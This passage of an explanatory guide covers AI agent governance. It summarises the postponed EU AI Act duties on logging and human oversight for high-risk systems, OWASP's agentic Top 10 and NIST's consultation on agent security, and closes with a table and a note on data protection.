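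These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements were late. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on August 2, 2028 for systems connected to the regulated products in Annex I. Guidance written before the change, including IAPP's, may still give the original start date of August 2, 2026.

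These rules apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. The new regulation also lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but this doesn't make every agent high-risk.

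OWASP and NIST offer advice that also applies to ordinary coding agents. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list covers risks such as tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and misplaced human trust in agents, and it suggests countermeasures. An auditor can use it to look for gaps in the inventory and tests.

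By early 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, had announced an initiative on standards for agents and was asking for comments on how to secure them, including how to identify an agent, authorize its actions and trace them afterwards. These topics overlap with OWASP's concern about identity and privilege, but NIST did not yet have a list to check against, as OWASP did.

| Source | What it asks for | Who it addresses | Status |
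|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic event logs | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that people can oversee and stop | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent oversight, monitoring and log retention | Deployers of high-risk systems | Binding from the same dates |
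| OWASP's Top 10 | Countermeasures for ten kinds of risk | Anyone who builds or uses agents | Advice |
| NIST's work on agents | Comments on security, identity and authorization | Industry and researchers | Consultation in early 2026 |

A contract can make advice binding, for instance if a customer requires a supplier to follow OWASP's list. Other laws may apply to an agent that isn't high-risk. The invented team's logs contain developers' names and customers' messages, so if the team works in the EU, data protection law already limits what it may record and how long it may keep the records.
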